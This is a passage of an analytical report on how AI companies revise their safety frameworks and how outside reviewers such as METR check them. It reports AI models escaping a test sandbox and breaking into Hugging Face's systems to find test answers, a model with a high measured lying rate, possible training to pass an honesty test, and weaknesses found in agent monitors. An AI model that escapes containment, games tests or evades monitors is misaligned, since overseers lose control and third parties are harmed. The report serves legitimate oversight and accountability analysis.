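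The timing of the change invites suspicion. Version 3.4 took effect a week before July 15, the date up to which the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by that date. Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any leading company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks companies should sometimes make real sacrifices to follow a rule that has come to look foolish, because the purpose of the rule was to agree on the response in advance.

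However, Anthropic releases models so often that almost any revision will come shortly before a release. Mowshowitz himself found the new wording harder to follow "but fine". The rewording also didn't keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

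Version 3.3 made the biological and chemical weapons threshold broader in one way and narrower in another. The old threshold covered weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19. But a model now crosses it only if it can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz worries that a model might help in some other way, for example by making many ordinary scientists somewhat better at the work. Anthropic said only that the new version better tracked "the threat model of concern", and it didn't credit anyone outside the company.

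### What became of GovAI's objections

Williams and Freund made their objections to version 3.0 specific enough to check against the current text.

| Objection to version 3.0 | Position in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Outside review is compulsory only in narrow conditions | Same conditions, but the Trust can also request a review |
| Anthropic decides what to redact | It still decides, but must disclose that each redaction exists |
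| No minimum staffing or spending for safety goals | None added |
| No board approval for releasing models above a set ability | Board approval only if comparisons with other developers play a major role in the decision |
| No promise to work with new review organizations | A general aim to make outside review regular practice |
| Nuclear and radiological risks removed without explanation | Still no explanation |

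Anthropic made some progress on the first two and little or none on the rest. The new redaction requirement changed less than it seems to, because the company says its previous Risk Report already met it.

The change to outside review is more substantial. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to get an outside review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and left out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to demand a review at any time, and Anthropic can't choose a reviewer without the Trust's approval. The change came within about two months of the GovAI analysis and addresses the same weakness, so GovAI may well have had some influence. But the board consults the Trust on every revision, and the Trust could have asked for the power itself.

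By August, the Trust hadn't used the power, according to Mowshowitz, who thought it should for the next report. Anthropic had nevertheless brought in METR voluntarily.

Meanwhile, the conditions for compulsory outside review became narrower. A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the AI research threshold, so when Anthropic made that threshold harder to cross in July, it also made a compulsory review less likely. Anthropic may not have intended this, since the changelog explains the new threshold entirely in terms of measuring AI progress. A critic who read only the section on outside review would have missed this effect.

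The July version also weakened an internal check. Anthropic used to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Now it must share them with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive for a growing workforce, which is plausible after a year of rapid hiring. But the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides something important, and there may now be fewer of them.

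## Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies

OpenAI has replaced its Preparedness Framework once since 2023, and Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times. Some changes matched what critics wanted, but neither company seems to have publicly credited a critic for any of them. The best-documented dispute is about whether OpenAI followed its framework. OpenAI later tightened the disputed practice, but only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

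### The versions so far

The table includes xAI because it is one of the few companies to have published a draft.

| Version | Main changes | Outside criticism before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta, Dec. 2023 | First version | – |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Two risk levels instead of four, persuasion removed, reports on safeguards added | Too little on misaligned models, and on abilities that tests miss |
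| Google DeepMind, 1.0, May 2024 | First version | – |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0, Feb. 2025 | Measures against deceptive models | Low rating from SaferAI |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0, Sept. 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation, more on models that resist shutdown | 20% from SaferAI, D+ from the AI Safety Index |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1, April 2026 | New type of threshold, tighter security, section on governance | Vague thresholds, unclear who acts on them |
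| xAI, draft, Feb. 2025 | First version | – |
| xAI, final, Aug. 2025 | Numerical limit on lying, weaker promise of outside testing | Index asked it to match Anthropic and OpenAI |

Version 2 still appears to be OpenAI's latest, although the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI previously said it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under version 2, OpenAI can release a model that reaches the High threshold if the company has taken steps to reduce the danger.

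That loosened the framework less than it seems to. Under the old rule, OpenAI scored a model again with its safeguards switched on, so a dangerous model could pass if the safeguards lowered its score. OpenAI calls this approach "flawed" in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may do badly on a weapons test while still being able to answer them, and someone who gets around the refusals can get those answers. Under version 2, OpenAI judges the model's ability and each safeguard separately, which is a better method.

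However, OpenAI only has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it decides what is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the new version clearly better but "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The review faults OpenAI for not saying how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

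OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote, but OpenAI put its exception in the main text and listed it among the key changes, which made it easier for critics to find.

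The most disputed change was OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of "severe harm", which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also said that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response doesn't excuse OpenAI from making its own. He also pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief. Such a model seems capable of causing severe harm, even by OpenAI's definition.

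Some changes in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework matched earlier criticism. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, argued that thresholds should account for the possibility that other people could get more out of a model than OpenAI could. Version 2 treats any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch had complained that the old framework contained a single sentence on alignment, and the new one has a table of possible safeguards against a misaligned model.

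OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) thanks "external researchers and industry peers" without naming any. The framework itself attributes ideas to two competitors, saying that OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Critics who want to change OpenAI's framework may therefore do well to persuade one of its competitors first, although companies can also copy weaker promises from each other.

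OpenAI explains the update mostly in terms of its own work: stronger models that need real safeguards, more frequent releases, more competitors and a year of experience. It also mentions advice from outside experts, but doesn't connect that advice to any particular change.

### Google DeepMind's three revisions

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework (2024) set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. According to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), version 2.0 came out the week before an international AI summit in Paris and added measures against models that might trick people into giving up control. xAI's draft and Meta's first framework appeared the same month. Companies that had made promises in Seoul were due to fulfill them by then, which explains the timing better than any particular criticism does.

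Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) describes the threshold as covering models that could change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. The two companies had access to much the same research and criticism, so their own judgments probably mattered more than what outsiders told them.

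Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling. SaferAI thought some of the definitions had become vaguer. Both could be right, since a company can narrow a definition to the worst cases while making it less clear which cases those are.

Version 3.1 looks more like a response to critics. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked Google DeepMind to clarify who acts on its thresholds, and in April 2026 the company added a section on governance. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but finds that section thin, with most decisions still left to internal judgment. If the new section was a response to the institute, it did not settle who acts on the thresholds.

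The security changes in version 3.1 were more substantial. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind supplemented the second level of RAND's security scale with protection against insiders and well-funded groups other than governments. The company may have learned from the criticism of Anthropic's narrower standard on insiders, or its security staff may simply have disagreed with Anthropic's staff.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

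OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model at that level enters "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use inside the company. A model that is good at hacking could otherwise sabotage research or get past the systems meant to contain it.

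The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by going ahead without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that the safeguards are needed only if a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown it. Nolan (2026) reported both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

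The framework's main table describes each risk in one column and lists the required safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear only in the risk column. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the safeguards aren't needed when the risk they address is absent. The critics say the safeguards always apply at this level because OpenAI put no such condition on them.

The critics seem to have the better reading, though the text is less clear than some of them claimed. An appendix lists ways to show that safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and the first is evidence that the model can't act autonomously. There would be little reason to list this if a lack of autonomy already exempted a model. A separate entry on long-range autonomy gives OpenAI some support. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category, which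 suggests that the company had the combination in mind.

Under their reading, OpenAI could still have used the model widely, but it would have had to make its case about autonomy in a formal report and support it with tests. That would have been difficult because OpenAI, by its own admission, had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

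But the system card also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing center, found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This makes the model's lack of autonomy less obvious than OpenAI's answer implied, though it doesn't prove that the model could carry out a whole attack without direction, which is closer to OpenAI's definition. The Midas Project similarly argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

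OpenAI and its critics barely disagreed about what the safeguards were. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. If the critics were right about the wording, OpenAI's own account shows that it didn't do what the wording required.

### Complaints about compliance

Most criticism of safety frameworks calls for different commitments, but the Midas Project asked OpenAI to do what the group believed OpenAI had already promised. A critic making this kind of complaint only has to persuade the company that the text requires a safeguard, not that the safeguard is wise. Since SB 53 took effect, the critic can also point to a possible fine.

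OpenAI chose to resolve the mismatch by changing its text rather than its conduct. In the system card, it called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. If it does, the framework will be clearer but weaker than critics had read it to be. OpenAI published that note with the model, before the allegation became news, so the public complaint doesn't explain it. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 requires little of companies, which may change their plans as needed but may not violate them or lie about them. His group said OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

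Nobody has publicly settled the dispute. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI has since published its separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, so a similar complaint today might depend on different wording.

Google DeepMind faced a similar complaint the same month. It had promised new tests whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". On February 12 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives The Midas Project's account of what happened next. Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older model's tests applied. When asked again,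 it said additional tests it had run showed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation.

Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. The questions at least prompted Google to mention tests it had left out of its first answer, though a statement that tests took place is much less useful than their results.

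xAI's case needed less interpretation. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders. In the August version, it said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it only chats.

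Because xAI's limit was a number, the violation was easy to spot, which is the main reason critics keep asking for numbers. But the number didn't make xAI comply. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the 50% limit. xAI might have started to take the limit seriously, or it might have trained the model to pass the test. Either way, the limit permits a model that lies almost half the time. METR also quotes xAI describing the thresholds and procedures in its framework as ones it "may utilize", which leaves xAI room not to apply even the numerical limit.

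### What changed after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it hadn't released, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They had worked independently for days, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026).

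"In February, we warned that OpenAI may have skipped on its required safeguards," Johnston told Nolan. He said the newer models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's earlier defense no longer worked. The breach shows how quickly a company can stop qualifying for an exemption that depends on what its models can't yet do. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex also had long-range autonomy, since the newer models were more capable.

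Critics had identified a real weakness when they asked about monitoring in February, five months before the breach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Following the critics' reading of the framework might still not have prevented the breach, because the disputed rule covers wide internal use and the models escaped during a test.

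OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the company's new monitoring practice. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the training or testing if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

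This change is much larger than any rewording and goes well beyond the after-the-fact checks of February. OpenAI attributes it to the breach, signs of dangerous hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and rapid progress in its research. The company doesn't mention The Midas Project or any other critic. The timing supports OpenAI's account, since it kept its position for months after the complaint and changed its practice within weeks of the breach.

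Critics had also asked whether the models in the breach had reached the framework's Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about this. Johnston thought that on a plain reading they had, but conceded that the wording left room for doubt. One of the threshold's two definitions requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this case included the most severe.

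Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra work continued under stricter security. Whether this was the promised halt depends on when OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards, which it was developing while deciding which work could resume. Even so, the framework seems to have contributed to a costly delay, which is more than many critics expected from a voluntary document.

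In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, but it still linked to the April 2025 version. It had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, though a review doesn't have to lead to a new version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI says it intends to involve outside organizations as its approach develops, but it hasn't promised to publish a draft.

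### When OpenAI asked for comments

OpenAI has been more open to the public on how its models should behave. Its public Model Spec sets out, for example, when a model should refuse a request and how it should handle political topics. In August 2025 the company published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people in several countries compared possible answers to contentious questions and explained which they preferred.

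OpenAI then compared their preferences with the answers the Model Spec favored, and the two mostly agreed. It turned the disagreements into proposed edits, adopted some of them and said which ones it had not adopted. It rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass persuasion, and postponed a change on erotica for adults until it had done more work on how to offer it safely.

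The political request shows that outsiders don't always want stricter rules. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework partly on the grounds that the Model Spec would deal with it. If the company had simply done what its participants asked, the rule would have become looser.

The survey also differed from notice-and-comment because OpenAI chose the questions and the participants, so nobody could use it to raise an objection the company hadn't asked about. But anyone could see how OpenAI handled the disagreements, whereas critics of the Preparedness Framework usually can't see what happened to their objections.

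A company has several reasons to consult on behavior more readily than on thresholds. Anyone who uses a chatbot can say whether an answer seems preachy or biased, while judging whether a model could help make a weapon takes expertise and, often, confidential test results. A bad rule about tone is easy to reverse, whereas a threshold can hold up a product worth billions of dollars. If the company publishes a draft threshold and then weakens it, everyone can see what it gave up. Lawyers may also worry about creating a record a regulator could use.

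The need for expertise is a good reason to consult biologists and security researchers on thresholds rather than a cross-section of the public, but it doesn't apply to every part of a framework. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Laboratory tests can't determine whether that minimum is right, so it would be reasonable to ask the people who would bear the risk.

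### Drafts, credit and refusals

Only two of the eight versions in the table, OpenAI's Beta and xAI's draft, were labeled as unfinished. OpenAI used its Beta for 16 months before replacing it, and xAI took six months to finish its draft. Neither company appears to have published the comments it received or explained how it dealt with them.

Companies mostly credit their revisions to competitors or to nobody in particular. OpenAI names Anthropic and Meta, while Google DeepMind's latest *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says only that it is "informed by the broader conversation" about such frameworks. All twelve companies METR compared say something about how they will update their frameworks, so they expect to keep revising them.

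Companies even more rarely explain why they refused a suggestion. OpenAI's change log has twelve entries, and none includes a proposal that the company considered and rejected. OpenAI, Google and xAI answered critics in 2025 and 2026 mostly through spokespeople, after someone had accused them of breaking a promise.

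## Reviewers with inside access

Public critics usually have to work from what a company publishes. A few outside organizations now see some of the evidence behind it, and Anthropic has revised its risk assessments during their reviews, which is a clearer effect than most public critics can show. But Anthropic revised reports about particular models rather than its safety framework, and reviewers get access by giving the company some control over what they publish.

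### What only an insider can check

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Nine say no and one skips the question. A summary that reads "All ten said no" overstates the result, and someone who sees only the summary can't tell.

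METR also thought the survey was too small, its questions were badly framed, and people tend to answer such questions unreliably. It judged that the evidence in the report didn't support Anthropic's conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, because its own later tests suggested that the model couldn't do this kind of research, and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

Reviewers with access can also attack a safeguard to see whether it works, which outside critics can't do. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published that result in March 2026. In October it reported similar findings at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

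### External review under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how outside reviews of Risk Reports should work. It requires Anthropic to arrange one when a report on a model past the AI research threshold is heavily redacted, or whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. Anthropic calls the process an experiment because no established organizations or procedures exist for it.

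Anthropic picks the reviewers, and the Trust has to approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, and they should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being tested. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be related to, dating or living with anyone at the company.

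Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with it. That wording is loose, since a team could depend on those companies for most of its reputation and still qualify.

The reviewers get a private version of the report. Anthropic can remove material from it only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and can't withhold something just because it is sensitive. Anthropic also expects to spend some time answering questions. But it promises reviewers only the report, not all the data behind it. Someone who reads only the full report can check whether the argument is consistent, but may not notice that a test result is missing. Anthropic can also split a report among several reviewers, so that no single reviewer has to see all of it.

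Anthropic sends out the report within a week of giving it to its board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it, so the review comes too late to affect that decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board sees the report.

The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risks further and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They must not disclose confidential details, such as a model's size or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

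Anthropic doesn't promise to answer the review or act on its recommendations. It also doesn't ask reviewers whether the policy's thresholds are in the right place. Reviewers can raise that themselves, but their main task is to judge whether Anthropic has described its models accurately. Each year, a third party separately checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

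### Revisions during earlier reviews

METR first tried this kind of review in 2025, on a pilot report about whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the work people gave them. Anthropic put the risk at very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. METR judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

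When two sides revise their drafts together, readers can't easily tell what was wrong with the first draft. METR handled this better the next year, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. METR (2026) expected the public report to be updated to resemble the March version. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers that version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

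METR again published two reviews for the February Risk Report, one of the report as received and one allowing for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It told readers to rely on the first. That was sensible, because the second alone would have made Anthropic's original work look better than it was. METR also promised another review if the public version differed in important ways.

These paired reviews are the closest thing in AI safety to the paper trail of US rulemaking. A reader can see what the reviewer objected to and how much of the objection remained after the company responded. METR almost certainly caused at least some of the revisions, since it was in contact with Anthropic while they were being made.

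OpenAI has done something similar. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on the company's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and described how OpenAI followed up.

All of these changes were to evidence and experiments. They can still make a framework work better, because a company that miscounts its own survey may wrongly decide that a model is below a threshold. But no one has shown that this kind of review led a company to make a stronger commitment.

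### The acceleration threshold in autumn 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report led to a more consequential disagreement. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the report's public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet made it twice as fast. Its AI research threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so this suggested the threshold was still some way off.

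The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version as just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

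Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but a reader could easily imagine 1.5. Only a reviewer who had seen the private estimate could point out how close the figure was to 2.

METR made that criticism in a review published on November 5, though it agreed with Anthropic that the models covered by the report posed little risk of catastrophe. The same day, METR published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

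METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

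Inside access affected that result. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the progress of Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. Including its unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to believe and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be at least twice as fast as it was before and twice as fast as expected without AI. Suppose progress has gone from 10 points a year to 20, and AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10. Without AI the pace would be 12, and 20 is only about 1.7 times that. METR's central guesses would therefore leave Anthropic just short of the threshold, while figures well within METR's range would put it over. METR's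 Ajeya Cotra nonetheless concluded, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that the threshold "has already been crossed".

Readers can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different figure.

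On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it wasn't relying on what it had observed in current ones.

The timing suggests that METR may have influenced Anthropic, but does not prove it. In August, Anthropic had said that it had "not yet" met the threshold. METR, which had access to Anthropic's data, challenged that, and Anthropic then announced that it had met the threshold. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, later wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

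But there are other good explanations. Anthropic's private estimate was already close to two in August, and its models kept improving. It also had to read METR's findings before publication to redact them, so it had more than five days to consider them and may have been preparing its own announcement. And a company that is about to sell shares can be sued for misleading investors, so its lawyers have a reason to disclose something like this whatever a reviewer thinks.

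Anthropic's stated reason also differs from METR's criticism. METR thought that models from July might already have crossed the threshold, while Anthropic pointed to models it hadn't built yet. METR probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that its models had not yet crossed the threshold. It would take internal drafts to establish whether METR changed the company's conclusion or only the timing and wording.

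The announcement may make compulsory outside reviews more likely. But the company based its finding on future models, so it could argue that its current ones don't count yet.

### Terms of access

METR worked on several projects at Anthropic in autumn 2026, under quite different terms.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
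| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Mainly scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| October 20 | Misalignment section of the August Risk Report | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions, minor changes |
| November 5 | Acceleration of AI research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

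For the first of these, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model for its own tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the second "relatively lightweight" and says that Anthropic's feedback didn't change any of its conclusions.

Anthropic announced better terms on October 15, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors and get company hardware and desks, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions.

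Giving up the veto is a real concession, because a company with a veto could block harsh reviews, approve friendly ones and leave the public thinking that every reviewer was satisfied. But giving it up doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. The October review, which Anthropic could have blocked, came out with nothing removed, while the November assessment was published without most of its best evidence.

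The subject probably explains much of the difference. In spring 2026 METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Competitors can learn more from data on how a company speeds up its research, but outsiders need that data to judge whether Anthropic has crossed its AI research threshold.

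In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to understand what happens inside AI models. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

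A delay can matter a lot when companies release new models every few weeks, because customers may have moved on to the next model by the time a warning comes out. The assessors can refuse a delay, but they may not want to if they hope to keep working with OpenAI. Having four groups makes it harder for one sympathetic reviewer to sway the overall assessment. But all four could miss a problem that falls between their agreed scopes, while a single team with broad access might find it.

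### The price of access

A month before Anthropic announced the new terms, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR couldn't serve as a real check on the company. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't make them leave.

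Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' employees. An accountant would generally have to give up an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Anthropic's policy now excludes reviewers who are living with or dating the people they review, but it doesn't mention past relationships or friendships. A stricter rule might be hard to apply, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know each other.

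METR has done more to protect itself financially. It doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does use a lot of free computing from the companies it assesses. Losing access would probably hurt METR more than losing the free computing, since it can't do this kind of work without a company's data.

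So far METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. It found the evidence in one Risk Report inadequate and said another could have been more informative. These criticisms count against the idea that METR stays silent to keep its access. They can't rule out milder effects, such as gentler wording or not pressing for one more dataset, and nobody knows how METR would react if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement.

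Reviewers also need to consider whether the company might deceive them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed that auditors be independent of the AI companies they assess and that audits have four levels of assurance. These range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to hold up even if the company tries to mislead the auditor. A review based only on a company's own report offers little protection against deception, and METR said afterward that the methods in its 2025 pilot wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game them. Employee-like access should help, because it's harder to keep a false story consistent across internal data and a dozen or more interviews.

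Another problem is that few reviewers are qualified. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss some kind of danger, they may miss it at both. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. More reviewers would help, but each one that holds confidential data is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

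Critics who aren't given inside access have the least information. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't stand to profit from faster AI could help decide what counts as safe. Outsiders could also judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly reviewer.

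Cotra accepts that reviewers will have to leave some things out, but METR's November assessment still fell well short of that ideal. Readers can check the calculations it based on the benchmark index, but they have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence it found more informative.

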